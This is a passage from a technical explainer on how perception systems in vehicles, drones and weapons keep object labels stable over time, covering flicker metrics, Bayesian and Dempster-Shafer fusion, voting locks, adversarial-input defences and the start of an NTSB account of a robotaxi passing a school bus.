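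*Beyond Benchmarks* makes a similar comparison for traffic signs filmed from a moving vehicle at night. The still images came from a public Indian dataset, and the video test used recordings from which the dataset's compilers had picked those images. The detection score in the table is mean average precision at 50% overlap, which is higher when a system finds more signs with fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct only if the class is right and the predicted box overlaps the annotated one by at least 50%.

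| Model | Detection score, still images | Detection score, video | Label accuracy, still images | Label accuracy, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-LLTS | 90.00% | 60.50% | 83.89% | 63.03% |
| YOLO-TS | 90.82% | 70.48% | 89.70% | 72.90% |
| LENS-Net | 94.46% | 65.73% | 88.38% | 68.59% |

All three models' detection scores fell by between 20 and 30 points. LENS-Net had the best detection score on still images, but YOLO-TS overtook it on video, so someone who chose a model from the still-image results could have chosen the wrong one.

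Part of the explanation is that the dataset's compilers had discarded frames with severe glare or motion blur. A vehicle's camera can't skip those frames, and labels are probably most likely to change in them. Another part is that the scoring treats each image separately, so a sign that a system misreads ten times in a row counts the same as ten signs it misreads once each.

The drop doesn't measure label changes directly, because missed signs lower both scores and the video annotators also marked signs that were blurred or partly hidden. The choice of recording is a less likely explanation for the drop, because the video scores come from a busy city drive, where Edge-TSR's detection score was higher than in rain or on unlit rural roads.

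### Drone footage and fixed points

A moving camera creates another problem, because the same spot in the image shows a different part of the scene from one frame to the next. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, the August 2026 drone study, measures how much of the apparent flicker this causes. Its main model, SegEarth-OV, is open-vocabulary, so users can supply the class names as text instead of using a list fixed in training. In this study, it used eight classes.

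The study compares three methods that label every pixel. It defines flicker as the share of pixels whose label changes between consecutive sampled frames. On one 20-frame recording, the results were:

| Method | Flicker |
|---|---|
| SAM, which outlines regions, plus a simple rule that assigns a class by area | 29.47% |
| SegFormer | 25.39% |
| SegEarth-OV | 15.73% |

These figures are weak evidence for ranking the methods because they come from a single scene, and the first figure depends partly on the rule added to SAM. SegEarth-OV's average rate over five scenes was 30.25%, almost twice its rate on the first scene.

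The study corrected for camera motion by using depth measurements and camera positions to match each point with the same physical point in the next frame. This correction lowered SegEarth-OV's average flicker from 30.25% to 26.24%, so camera motion accounted for about an eighth of the measured flicker.

The study also tracks the labels of fixed places across more than two frames. It divides the scene into 20-centimetre cubes, collects the labels that each cube receives from different frames, and calculates the share that agree with the cube's most common label. This shows how consistently the system labels each place as the drone moves, and how many observations support that conclusion.

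The average agreement was 0.957, but cubes that appeared in only one frame automatically scored 1, which raised the average. When the study repeated the analysis with three broad classes, these made up 57.9% of the cubes, while cubes with two or more observations scored about 0.87. Moving cars scored 0.960 overall, but only 0.773 for cubes that appeared in at least three frames.

Worse data can make the system look more stable. When the study added a 0.3% error to the depth measurements, fewer observations landed in the same cube and the overall agreement rose from 0.957 to 0.978. Any stability score therefore needs to be reported with a count of repeated observations. The scores also don't measure whether the labels were right, since the study had only one suitable annotated frame per recording to check them against. Fixed cubes suit buildings and roads better than people and vehicles, which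 testers have to track as they move.

### Choosing what to count

The flip rate depends heavily on the frame rate. A label that changes once a second has a flip rate of about 3% at 30 frames a second and 50% at two frames a second. Counting changes per minute gives 60 in both cases. *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry* (2026), a study of surgical video, counts label changes per minute for each of 28 sectors of the image.

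Counting label changes per minute still misses those that happen between samples. If a label changes from "cyclist" to "pedestrian" and back within 0.2 seconds, a test at two frames a second will probably miss it. In two of the drone recordings, sampling 80 frames instead of 20 along the same flight reduced overall agreement from 0.981 to 0.940, because more cubes had repeated observations that could disagree.

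The safest choice is to test at the rate the planner receives labels and to state whether repeated labels count. Edge-TSR normally runs its classifier on every third frame and repeats the last label in between. Counting the repeated labels would cut its flip rate to about a third without making its labels any steadier.

Requiring a minimum track length reduces noise, because a track with only two observations can only have a flip rate of 0% or 100%. But a minimum of five observations could also remove the short track of a child who runs out from between parked cars. A tester can report short tracks separately instead of discarding them.

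The flip rate for a set of tracks also depends on how the tester averages it. Suppose one track has 5 observations and another has 201, and each contains two label changes. Their flip rates are 50% and 1%, so the average per track is 25.5%. If the tester instead pools all the pairs of consecutive observations, the flip rate is 4/204, or about 2%. Averaging per track gives a briefly visible object the same weight as one that stays in view, while pooling gives most of the weight to the longer track.

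### When the tracker hides or invents changes

The accuracy of a flip rate calculated from tracks depends on the tracker. A tracker that matches detections by class, as Autoware's does, can split one object's record into two tracks when its label changes, and neither track then contains the change. *CORT* (2024) describes a case in which a tracker matches only within a class and the detector briefly mistakes a car for a bus.

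If such a tracker processed system A's labels, it could put the seven "cyclist" observations in one track and the three "pedestrian" observations in another. A five-observation minimum would then discard the second track. The remaining track would have 100% consistency and 100% accuracy, even though the system changed its label three times and was wrong in three of the ten frames.

Edge-TSR avoids this problem because its detector finds signs without classifying them, so the tracker doesn't use the class. The tracker in *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) also matches detections regardless of class.

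A label can also change because the tracker confuses two objects. If a cyclist passes a pedestrian and the track jumps from one to the other, the track's label changes even though the classifier was right about both. To separate tracking errors from classification errors, a tester can have people mark which detections belong to each real object, then calculate the flip rate for each object regardless of the track numbers the system assigned.

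The evaluation can also remove label changes. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) describes a test that used only the parts of tracks in which "car" was the most likely class. Schäfer and colleagues scored each of their roadside tracks by its most common label, so a track could count as correct even if almost half its labels were wrong.

### Objects that really change

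The flip rate counts a label change against the system even when the change is correct, as when a cyclist gets off and walks. To allow for this, the tester needs annotations that show when the real class changed. These annotations take work to produce. Shankar and colleagues had to update the annotations of 41% of the central frames they kept from one dataset.

People can rarely mark the exact moment of a change, so the surgical study uses an interval from the last annotated frame before the change to the first annotated frame after it. If a system changes its label within the interval, its error is zero. Otherwise, its error is the time between its label change and the nearer end of the interval.

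Suppose an annotator marks the woman as cycling at 12.0 seconds and walking at 12.5 seconds. A system that changes her label at 12.2 seconds has no error. One that changes it at 13.4 seconds has kept a stale label for at least 0.9 seconds, and one that changes it at 11.5 seconds has done so at least 0.5 seconds too early. The surgical study reports early and missed changes separately, which matters because a system that never changes its label has no delay to include in an average.

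The study also counts how often the clinicians' own labels change from one annotated frame to the next, as a reference for the system's count. A system that matches this count could still be wrong, since its changes could come at the wrong times. The clinicians' count can also miss changes that begin and end between two annotated frames.

### Delay and long errors

For safety, the time until a system reaches the right label and keeps it is often more useful than the flip rate. The four systems from the ten-frame example look quite different on this measure:

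| System | First correct label | First correct label that lasts | Longest wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |
| B | Never | Never | 1.0 s |
| C | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| D | 0 s | Never | 0.3 s |

The times start at the first frame, and "lasts" means until the end of the track. System D is the fastest to reach a correct label but loses it just before the track ends. On a long track, one late error would spoil an otherwise good result, so a tester might instead require the label to last for one second.

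Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, show that the criterion for success can change how models compare. Their models predict whether a motorway driver will stay in lane or move left or right. When a single correct prediction was enough, a model that judged each frame separately did about as well as one that carried evidence forward. When the prediction had to stay correct until the car crossed the line, the model that carried evidence forward did better for warning times of up to about three seconds.

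Ordinary detection scores change little when detections are delayed. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, removed the first five detections of every object from one detector's output. The detector's mean average precision fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while its average delay, by their measure, rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames.

Delay alone can also be misleading, because a detector that reports objects everywhere will find the real ones immediately. Mao and colleagues therefore compare delays at fixed false-alarm rates. They also cap each delay at 30 frames so that a few very difficult objects don't dominate the average. The same precautions apply to labels, because a system that labels everything a pedestrian has no delay in recognising pedestrians.

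The longest time an object keeps a wrong label shows how long a planner might have to act on bad information. *Following the Flow* (2026) uses a similar measure for detection, the longest run of frames in which a system misses a target. At 20 metres a second, a car travels 20 metres during a one-second error. Ten errors of 0.1 seconds reduce accuracy by the same amount, but a planner that smooths its inputs might handle them easily. A system like Uber's, which discarded an object's history at every label change, might handle them worse. A tester therefore needs to know how the planner uses labels before deciding which measure matters most.

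### Weighting errors by their consequences

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores missed objects and false detections by the braking or steering they would demand. On two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's threshold for critical errors.

For an object moving at constant speed, the braking required is *v*² ÷ 2(*d* − *vt*), where *v* is the speed at which the car is closing on the object, *d* is the distance and *t* is the reaction time. Suppose a car approaches a stationary person at 20 metres a second and needs 0.3 seconds to react. If it recognises the danger at 80 metres, it has to brake at 2.7 m/s². If a wrong label delays recognition by two seconds, only 40 metres remain and the car has to brake at 5.9 m/s². For a missed object, Kaul and colleagues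 treat required braking of 4 m/s² or more as critical.

Multiplying the average braking demand during a false detection by how long the error lasts gives an estimate of the speed lost. In one case, the system spent 19 seconds tracking a car that wasn't there. The braking demand never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the estimated loss was 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h. Accounting for duration also changed how two systems compared on one dataset. AB3DMOT had fewer false car tracks than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its total estimated speed loss was about 50% higher.

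These scores help a tester choose which errors to examine, but Kaul and colleagues say they are not suitable for safety certification. The test for possible collisions ignores lanes, and on one dataset about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path. The scores also don't cover wrong labels directly, but a tester could treat a wrong label as a missed object if it makes the planner ignore the object.

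A more direct method is to test the planner itself. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong and Nguyen, 2026) inserts hypothetical objects into a scene and records where they would change the planner's action. It uses the results to choose which parts of the image to process at high resolution. On three driving datasets, this led to the same action in about 98% of frames as processing the whole image at high resolution, with about a quarter of the pixels.

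A tester can also use the replay test for tracing dependencies to count the label changes that alter the planner's action. In Tempe, this count would have missed much of the problem, because most changes between "vehicle" and "other" only replaced one harmless-looking prediction with another. The tester should also replay the whole track with the correct label and compare the resulting plan with the one the system made.

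## Combining sensor readings into a steady label

A system can make its labels steadier by basing each one on several readings instead of only the latest. It can take a vote over recent labels, average their scores, or keep a probability for each class and update it with every reading. These methods all need time to gather readings, so they can keep a label after it has become stale.

### Updating a probability

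The standard way to keep a running probability is Bayesian updating. Suppose an object is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a bicycle, and the classifier labels either one correctly in 70% of frames. A "pedestrian" reading is 7/3 times as likely to come from a pedestrian as from a bicycle, so it multiplies the odds that the object is a pedestrian by 7/3. A "bicycle" reading multiplies them by 3/7.

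| Reading | Odds, pedestrian to bicycle | Probability of pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Pedestrian | 2.33 | 0.700 |
| Pedestrian | 5.44 | 0.845 |
| Bicycle | 2.33 | 0.700 |
| Pedestrian | 5.44 | 0.845 |

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. The "bicycle" reading cancels one of the "pedestrian" readings, but the label stays "pedestrian". A system that used only the latest reading would have changed its label twice.

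When the classifier provides scores instead of a single label, the system multiplies each class's running probability by its latest score, divides by how common the class is, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The division is needed because a well-calibrated score already reflects how common the class is. If 90% of objects are pedestrians, a score of 0.9 for "pedestrian" adds no evidence. Without the division, multiplying two such scores and rescaling would give a probability of 0.988.

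Multiplying scores can work better than voting, because a vote ignores how confident each reading was. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* compares the two methods on simulated bursts of four animal photographs, taken a second apart. On one dataset, with the best tracker, accuracy was 45.2% for single images, 48.8% with a majority vote and 51.4% with multiplied scores. On another, the figures were 22.3%, 23.2% and 23.5%, so the benefit varies between datasets. The method assumes that the tracker has linked photographs of the same animal.

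An object's motion, as well as its appearance, can help classify it. The tracker in *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) has a separate motion model for each class and keeps class probabilities for every track. It updates these probabilities by comparing each model's prediction with the new measurement, so if an object keeps moving like a bicycle, the probability assigned to that class gradually rises.

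### Similar frames and false confidence

The calculation above treats each reading as independent evidence, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical. If a shadow makes a cyclist look like a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably do the same in the next nine.

Ten "pedestrian" readings in a row raise the odds to about 4,800 to 1, a probability of 0.9998. If the frames are so alike that together they provide only as much evidence as one reading, the correct probability is still 0.7. The system would then be wrong in three out of ten such cases while reporting an error rate of about one in 4,800.

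Even a tiny bias can build up when scores are multiplied across views. *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that scores two classes at 0.49 and 0.51 from each of 50 neighbouring viewpoints. Multiplying the scores gives the second class a probability of 88%, although each view was mostly noise.

One remedy is to calibrate the classifier's scores on single images. Marques and colleagues tested this on indoor scenes, where the classifier labels each point in a 3D map using images a moving camera takes from many angles. They used temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw outputs by a fixed number before converting them to probabilities. A larger number lowers the classifier's confidence. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting every class equally.

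| Model | Scaling tuned on | Gap on single images | Gap on the combined map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segformer | No scaling | 0.124 | 0.451 |
| Segformer | Single images | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Segformer | Combined map | 0.546 | 0.176 |
| ESANet | No scaling | 0.187 | 0.292 |
| ESANet | Single images | 0.159 | 0.294 |
| ESANet | Combined map | 0.656 | 0.177 |

Calibrating the scores on single images made almost no difference to the map. Tuning the scaling on the map worked much better, but it made the single-image scores badly calibrated. Engineers therefore have to check the calibration of the combined probability that the planner receives.

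Another remedy is to average the scores instead of multiplying them. Fifty scores of 0.51 then still give 0.51. But further readings with the same score never raise the average, even when the readings are independent. A compromise is to count each reading as a fraction of an independent one. If ten frames contain as much evidence as two independent readings, the system can raise each factor of 7/3 to the power of one fifth, and ten "pedestrian" readings then give 0.845 instead of 0.9998. Marques and colleagues built a method that learns such a compromise from data, and it usually beat the alternatives on either accuracy or calibration.

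Better calibration may not improve behaviour much. When Marques and colleagues used averaging in a simulated robot that searches for objects, it succeeded in 60.4% of trials, against 59.6% for the original robot, which didn't average its views. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

Double counting can also happen inside the software, when data from one sensor reach the same estimate by two routes. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026) describes this problem in AICON, a robot-control system made of linked estimators. Wherever the links form a loop, an estimator can treat the same information as two independent pieces of evidence. Cautious rules for combining estimates, such as Covariance Intersection, avoid this but discard some real information. AICON's designers have to decide where to use them.

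### Letting old evidence fade

The basic update also assumes that the object's class never changes. If a person gets on a bicycle after 100 "pedestrian" readings, the system would need 100 "bicycle" readings to bring the odds back to even.

Assuming a small chance that the class changes between readings solves this. If that chance is 1%, the system replaces the probability *p* with 0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) before each update. The probability of "pedestrian" then never rises above about 0.992, however long the history, and five "bicycle" readings in a row are enough to change the label. Short sequences change only slightly, and the four readings in the first example now give 0.833 instead of 0.845.

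The size of the allowance should depend on how often objects really change. At ten readings a second, an allowance of 1% means a change every ten seconds on average, which is far too often for most road users. With an allowance of one change every ten minutes, or 1 in 6,000 readings, the label takes ten "bicycle" readings, or about a second, to change. Other systems weaken old evidence directly, as Schäfer and colleagues' roadside lidar does with its fading factor. *Seg2Track++* (2026) applies a similar decay to the probability that a tracked object exists, based on the number of frames since the tracker last matched it to a detection.

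Omidshafiei, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Noise Inference for Robust Real-time Probabilistic Object Classification*, show what can happen without such an allowance. They trained a classifier in a well-lit room to recognise three small robots, then ran it on a drone under different lighting. For one of the robots, a quadrotor, the classifier gave all three classes nearly equal scores. The basic update turned these weak scores into high confidence that the quadrotor was an iRobot, a wheeled robot, and the probability of "quadrotor" fell towards zero. When the lighting improved after about 70 frames, the classifier began to favour the right class, but the running probability hardly changed.

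Omidshafiei and colleagues' own method identified the quadrotor after seven frames. It estimates how noisy the classifier's scores usually are for each class, then calculates how typical the latest scores would be of each class. Their example has three classes with noise settings of 1, 6 and 20, where a lower number means noisier scores. Under their formula, a reading that scores all three classes equally is about 26 times as likely to come from the first class as from the second. An indecisive reading can therefore be good evidence for a class that is always hard to classify.

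This method still assumes a fixed class. To handle new objects coming into view, Omidshafiei and colleagues used only the latest 12 frames, at about 13 frames a second, so frames more than a second old did not affect the label.

### A vote with a lock

Edge-TSR, the traffic-sign recogniser tested in *Beyond Benchmarks*, uses a simpler rule that an engineer can check by hand. It combines a vote with hysteresis, so changing a label takes more evidence than keeping it. For each tracked sign, the rule works as follows:

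1. Store the label and confidence of the last five readings.
2. Use the most common label among them as the output.
3. Lock that label if at least three of the five readings agree on it and their average confidence is above 0.60. Never lock "unknown" in this way.
4. Keep the locked label whatever any single reading shows, and ignore "unknown" readings.
5. Replace the locked label only if another label has at least three of the five readings and its average confidence is more than 0.05 above that of the locked label.

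The following invented sequence uses the same thresholds for a speed-limit sign that shows 80. At first the sign is far away, and the classifier misreads it.

| Reading | Label and confidence | Votes in the window | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 (0.62) | 60: 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 (0.66) | 60: 2 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 (0.55) | 60: 2, 80: 1 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 (0.70) | 60: 3, 80: 1 | 60, locked at 0.66 |
| 5 | 80 (0.68) | 60: 3, 80: 2 | 60 |
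| 6 | 80 (0.75) | 60: 2, 80: 3 | 60, because 80 averages only 0.66 |
| 7 | 80 (0.82) | 60: 1, 80: 4 | 60, because 80 averages only 0.70 |
| 8 | 80 (0.86) | 60: 1, 80: 4 | 80, because it now averages 0.78 |
| 9 | 60 (0.90) | 60: 1, 80: 4 | 80 |

"80" needs an average confidence above 0.71 to override the lock. A plain vote would have switched to "80" at the sixth reading, so the lock delays the switch by two readings. At Edge-TSR's rate of about five readings a second, the delay is 0.4 seconds, or 8 metres at the 71 km/h the test vehicle reached. The lock also makes the system ignore the confident mistake at the ninth reading. The output changes only once, compared with four changes in the classifier's own labels.

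The margin can make a high-confidence label permanent. If the system locks a label at 0.95 and that figure stays fixed, no other label can replace it, because an average confidence can't exceed 1. A designer could avoid this by letting the lock expire or by lowering its stored confidence over time.

Objects outside the class list are another problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* shows a decorative blue roadside board that the classifier labelled a direction sign with 89% confidence. The rule would lock that label and ignore later "unknown" readings, although "unknown" is the only correct label available.

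### How much the lock helped

On video from a busy city drive, the full rule raised Edge-TSR's accuracy from 64.75% with per-frame labels to 75.33%, a gain of 10.58 percentage points. The rule took only 0.07 milliseconds per processed frame. Voting alone added just 0.42 points, and locking alone cut accuracy by 2.11 points. Voting and locking probably work better together because the lock then protects a label that the vote has already filtered.

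The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same busy city scenario. In rain, Edge-TSR's recall (the share of signs of each class that it found and labelled correctly) was 73%, about the same as in the city. But its precision (the share of its labels that were right) fell from 75% in the city to 54% in rain. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes this as a trade-off in which the lock keeps earlier labels while rain reduces the classifier's confidence.

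The result was less favourable in a second test, in which the researchers added Edge-TSR's tracking, voting, locking and filtering to YOLO-TS, the strongest of the other models they tested on video.

| Measure | YOLO-TS alone | YOLO-TS with the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 58.58% | 67.49% |
| Recall | 66.92% | 57.99% |
| Accuracy | 72.90% | 66.98% |
| Detection score | 70.48% | 55.84% |

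*Beyond Benchmarks* gives two reasons for the fall in the detection score. One of Edge-TSR's filters relabels small advertisements as "unknown". It did this to 13.4% of YOLO-TS's detections, and the scoring counted them as errors. The tracker also left out 7.4% of the detections, mostly uncertain ones on tracks it had not yet confirmed. Both changes probably lowered the accuracy too, because accuracy here is the share of all annotated signs that the system finds and labels correctly.

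The test changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that locking itself harmed YOLO-TS, but it does show that a rule that helps one model won't necessarily help another. It also puts the 10.58 points in context, because Edge-TSR was less accurate than YOLO-TS without the rule and only 2.43 points more accurate with it. An engineer who adds such a rule should measure the whole system before and after, including any objects the rule removes.

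Training can also reduce flicker before any readings are combined. In *Bridging Images and Videos*, Woo, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a tracker to recognize a very large number of classes, with an added penalty intended to prevent "semantic flicker" between similar ones. Unlike a longer vote, this adds no delay while the system is running.

### When sensors disagree

A vehicle's camera and lidar can give the same object different labels at the same moment. The simplest sound approach is to weight each sensor by its reliability. Suppose that in daylight the camera distinguishes pedestrians from bicycles correctly 90% of the time and the lidar 60% of the time. If the camera's label is "pedestrian" and the lidar's is "bicycle", the odds that the object is a pedestrian are 9/1 × 4/6 = 6, a probability of 0.86.

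A sensor's reliability depends on the conditions. If the camera is right only 55% of the time at night, the same two labels leave the camera's with a probability of 0.45, and the combined label becomes "bicycle". A system that uses the daylight figure at night will favor the less reliable sensor, so testers have to measure reliability separately for darkness, rain and distance. They also have to check whether the sensors tend to fail together, because multiplying the odds is valid only if their errors are independent.

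Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, represents doubt differently. It can assign part of a sensor's support to a set of classes, such as "pedestrian or bicycle", rather than only to single classes. The amount assigned to each class or set is called its mass, and the masses add up to 1. This lets the system distinguish a sensor with evidence for both classes from one with no evidence either way.

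Dempster's rule combines two sensors by multiplying every mass from one with every mass from the other. Dezert and Smarandache, in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, write it as:

*m*(*B*) = (sum of *m*₁(*X*) × *m*₂(*Y*) over all pairs whose overlap is *B*) ÷ (1 − *K*)

Here *K* is the conflict, the sum of the products of all pairs that have no overlap. Suppose the camera assigns 0.6 to "pedestrian" and 0.4 to "either", while the lidar assigns 0.5 to "bicycle" and 0.5 to "either". The products are 0.3 for "pedestrian", 0.2 for "bicycle", 0.2 for "either" and 0.3 for the conflict between "pedestrian" and "bicycle". The rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.7, which gives about 0.43 for "pedestrian", 0.29 for "bicycle" and 0.29 for "either".

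Discarding the conflict can produce absurd results when the conflict is large. The best-known example comes from Lotfi Zadeh, and the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Neutrosophy, Neutrosophic Logic, Neutrosophic Set* repeat it. One doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. A second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. They agree only on the tumour, which gets a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the conflict is 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1, so under the rule the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors considered very unlikely.

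In a car, the same numbers would produce a dangerous result. If the camera assigns 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "plastic bag", and the lidar assigns 0.99 to "bicycle" and 0.01 to "plastic bag", the combined label is "plastic bag" with complete certainty.

Researchers disagree about how serious this objection is. Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, explains the theory in terms of databases and questions whether conflicting evidence can be combined at all. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, proposes a different model of what the masses mean, in which Zadeh's argument doesn't rule out Dempster's rule. The conclusion does follow if both sources are completely reliable, because the first excludes concussion, the second excludes meningitis, and only the tumour is left.

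No sensor should rule out a class completely. Ordinary Bayesian multiplication gives the same absurd answer because each sensor gives the other's preferred class a probability of zero. Suppose instead that the camera gives 0.98 to "pedestrian", the lidar gives 0.98 to "bicycle", and each gives 0.01 to each of the other two classes. Multiplying and rescaling then gives about 0.497 each for "pedestrian" and "bicycle", and only 0.005 for "plastic bag".

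### Keeping the conflict visible

Another solution is to keep the conflict in the result instead of discarding it. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several rules that do this on a milder version of Zadeh's example. Applied to the car, they give:

| Rule | Where the conflict goes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Nowhere, as the rule discards it | Plastic bag: 1 |
| Yager | To "any class" | Any class: 0.9999; plastic bag: 0.0001 |
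| Dubois–Prade | To the two classes in conflict | Pedestrian or bicycle: 0.9801; pedestrian or bag: 0.0099; bicycle or bag: 0.0099; plastic bag: 0.0001 |

Yager's result amounts to "unknown", which at least avoids false certainty. The Dubois–Prade result is more useful because it preserves the point on which the sensor readings agree, that the object is almost certainly a road user. A planner could slow down and leave room without knowing which kind.

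An "unknown" label is safe only if the rest of the system handles it cautiously, and Uber's system did not. The system should also record how much the sensor readings conflict, since a sudden rise can point to a dirty lens or a misaligned sensor.

Two sensors can give an object different labels and both be right. If the camera assigns all its belief mass to "pedestrian" and the lidar assigns all of its mass to "bicycle", Dempster's rule gives no result because it has to divide zero by zero. Dezert and Smarandache allow an object to belong to more than one class, so their rule assigns all the mass to "pedestrian and bicycle", a reasonable description of a person pushing a bicycle. But conflict can also mean that the system has wrongly matched the camera's detection of a pedestrian to the lidar's detection of a nearby cyclist. A better rule for combining labels won't fix a wrong match, so the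 match is worth checking before interpreting the conflict.

### Steadiness against delay

Every method in this section makes the label steadier by waiting for more evidence. The table shows the trade-off between steadiness and delay for a simple majority vote at ten readings a second, when each reading is right 70% of the time and errors are independent. The distance is for a car travelling at 20 metres a second.

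| Readings in the window | Chance that the vote is wrong | New readings needed after a real change | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1 | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| 3 | 22% | 2 | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| 5 | 16% | 3 | 0.3 s | 6 m |
| 9 | 10% | 5 | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| 15 | 5% | 8 | 0.8 s | 16 m |

The delays assume that the object changes just after a reading and that every later reading is right. Misreadings would make them longer.

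Similar frames make the trade-off worse. If all the frames in a window share the same mistake, the vote is wrong 30% of the time however long the window is, but a longer window still takes longer to register a real change. Spacing the readings out can therefore help more than adding more of them. Edge-TSR scored slightly better when it classified every third frame than when it classified every frame (80.5 against 78.3 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall), possibly because a single burst of glare can fill a window of five consecutive frames.

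Spacing readings too far apart also causes problems. When Edge-TSR skipped more frames under heavy load, its recall fell by 19 to 26 percentage points, while its speed rose by only 11% to 13%. The load was highest where there were many signs, so the system skipped more frames where it had more signs to recognize.

The right window also depends on how long an object stays in view. At 71 km/h, a sign visible for two to three seconds gives Edge-TSR enough readings to lock a label, but *Beyond Benchmarks* reports a few failures at high speed when signs were visible for less time. It suggests shorter windows and lower thresholds at high speed, and longer windows in slow city traffic.

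A system can switch to a label faster than it switches back. For example, it could label an object "pedestrian" after two consecutive readings but require five to remove the label, because missing a person is usually worse than slowing down for a lamp post. If each reading of a lamp post had an independent 30% chance of being "pedestrian", the chance of two in a row would be 9%, so the two-reading rule would cause a lot of needless slowing unless the classifier were more accurate.

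Components don't all need the same output. The planner can use the running probability, which changes with each reading, while the operator's display shows a steadier label. The car can then adjust its speed for a person crossing the road before the label changes. The designer has to decide which output each component on the dependency list should use, and test the delay at each one.

### Deliberately misleading inputs

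Someone can also mislead a sensor on purpose, either to change a label or to keep a wrong one in place. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes digital changes to sensor data from physical changes to objects or scenes. It adds that models that process video, unlike single-image models, face threats that develop over time.

Voting and locking offer some protection because the other readings usually outvote those affected by a brief disturbance. But if a deception lasts long enough for the system to lock onto the wrong label, that label can persist after the deception ends. Making a lock harder to escape therefore doesn't always make a system more secure. Interference can also keep the readings so inconsistent that the system never settles on a label. Flip rate would reveal this instability, but not a wrong label that stays locked.

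Several defences look for inconsistencies that an ordinary scene wouldn't produce:

- *AD²* (2026) proposes a detector that checks whether cameras with overlapping views agree, and whether each view changes plausibly from one moment to the next. It works on images, so it suits end-to-end driving systems that have no object labels to compare.
- *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares two models that analyse the same image, one that draws boxes around objects and one that traces their outlines. A mismatch suggests that someone has manipulated the image.

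Another approach is to make the classifier itself harder to fool. In adversarial training, a model learns from misleading examples. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists a 2025 example by Blazevic and colleagues, who used this method on an object detector in a driving simulator. It mainly helps with the kinds of deception that the training covers. Poisoned training data, which corrupts the model, needs separate defences.

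Consistency checks can miss a deception that looks the same from every camera and in every frame, and two models that use the same image can both be fooled by it. A sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar, provides a more independent check. Consistency checks can also raise false alarms when a real event, such as leaving a dark tunnel, changes the image abruptly, so testers need to measure false alarms as well as detections.

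A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which label is right. The safest response is to release any lock and treat the object as unknown until independent readings agree. In a weapon, the system should also withhold permission to strike.

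## When intelligence or a person's answer changes the class

Sensor readings arrive many times a second, so a system can use the others to correct a bad one. An intelligence record or a remote operator's answer may arrive only once, without a confidence score, and it can replace a correct label from the sensors. The system should therefore weigh it as evidence, based on its age and quality, rather than accept it automatically.

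### What to store with the information

Take the earlier example of the drone that receives a record listing a lorry's number plate as a hospital's. How far the drone should rely on that record depends on who supplied it, when someone last saw the lorry at the hospital, and how often such records turn out to be wrong. The same details matter for a person's answer about a bus and for a file on a building:

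| Detail | An operator's answer about a bus | A record of a building |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The operator, and the images on the operator's screen | The analyst, and the images or reports the analyst used |
| Date | The moment the camera took the images | The day someone last observed the building |
| Expiry | A few seconds | Weeks or months, with a fresh check before any strike |
| Reliability | How often operators miss active signals, and how often they report signals that are off | How often old records of this kind prove wrong |
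| Authority | Can make the car stop, but can't release it alone | Can suspend a strike, but can't permit one alone |
| Copies | The car and the operator's console | The target database, the strike plan and every map made from them |

The date on a record has to be the date of the observation. If a clerk re-enters a 2013 observation in 2025, the record looks new, but the information in it is twelve years old.

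When an object's label is corrected, it is easy to overlook copies of the old one. Suppose a correction has to reach five systems, and each transfer works 98% of the time. The chance that all five receive it is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so about one correction in ten leaves a stale label somewhere. Each system should therefore confirm that it has the new version, and no component should act on a system's copy before that confirmation.

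Copies can also create false agreement. If a label is copied from one source into three databases, an operator could easily count them as three independent sources. This is the same double counting that makes ten similar video frames look like strong evidence. Storing the original source with each copy lets the operator see that all three labels have the same origin.

### The school bus in Austin

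On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo was coming the other way. A preliminary account, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives this sequence:

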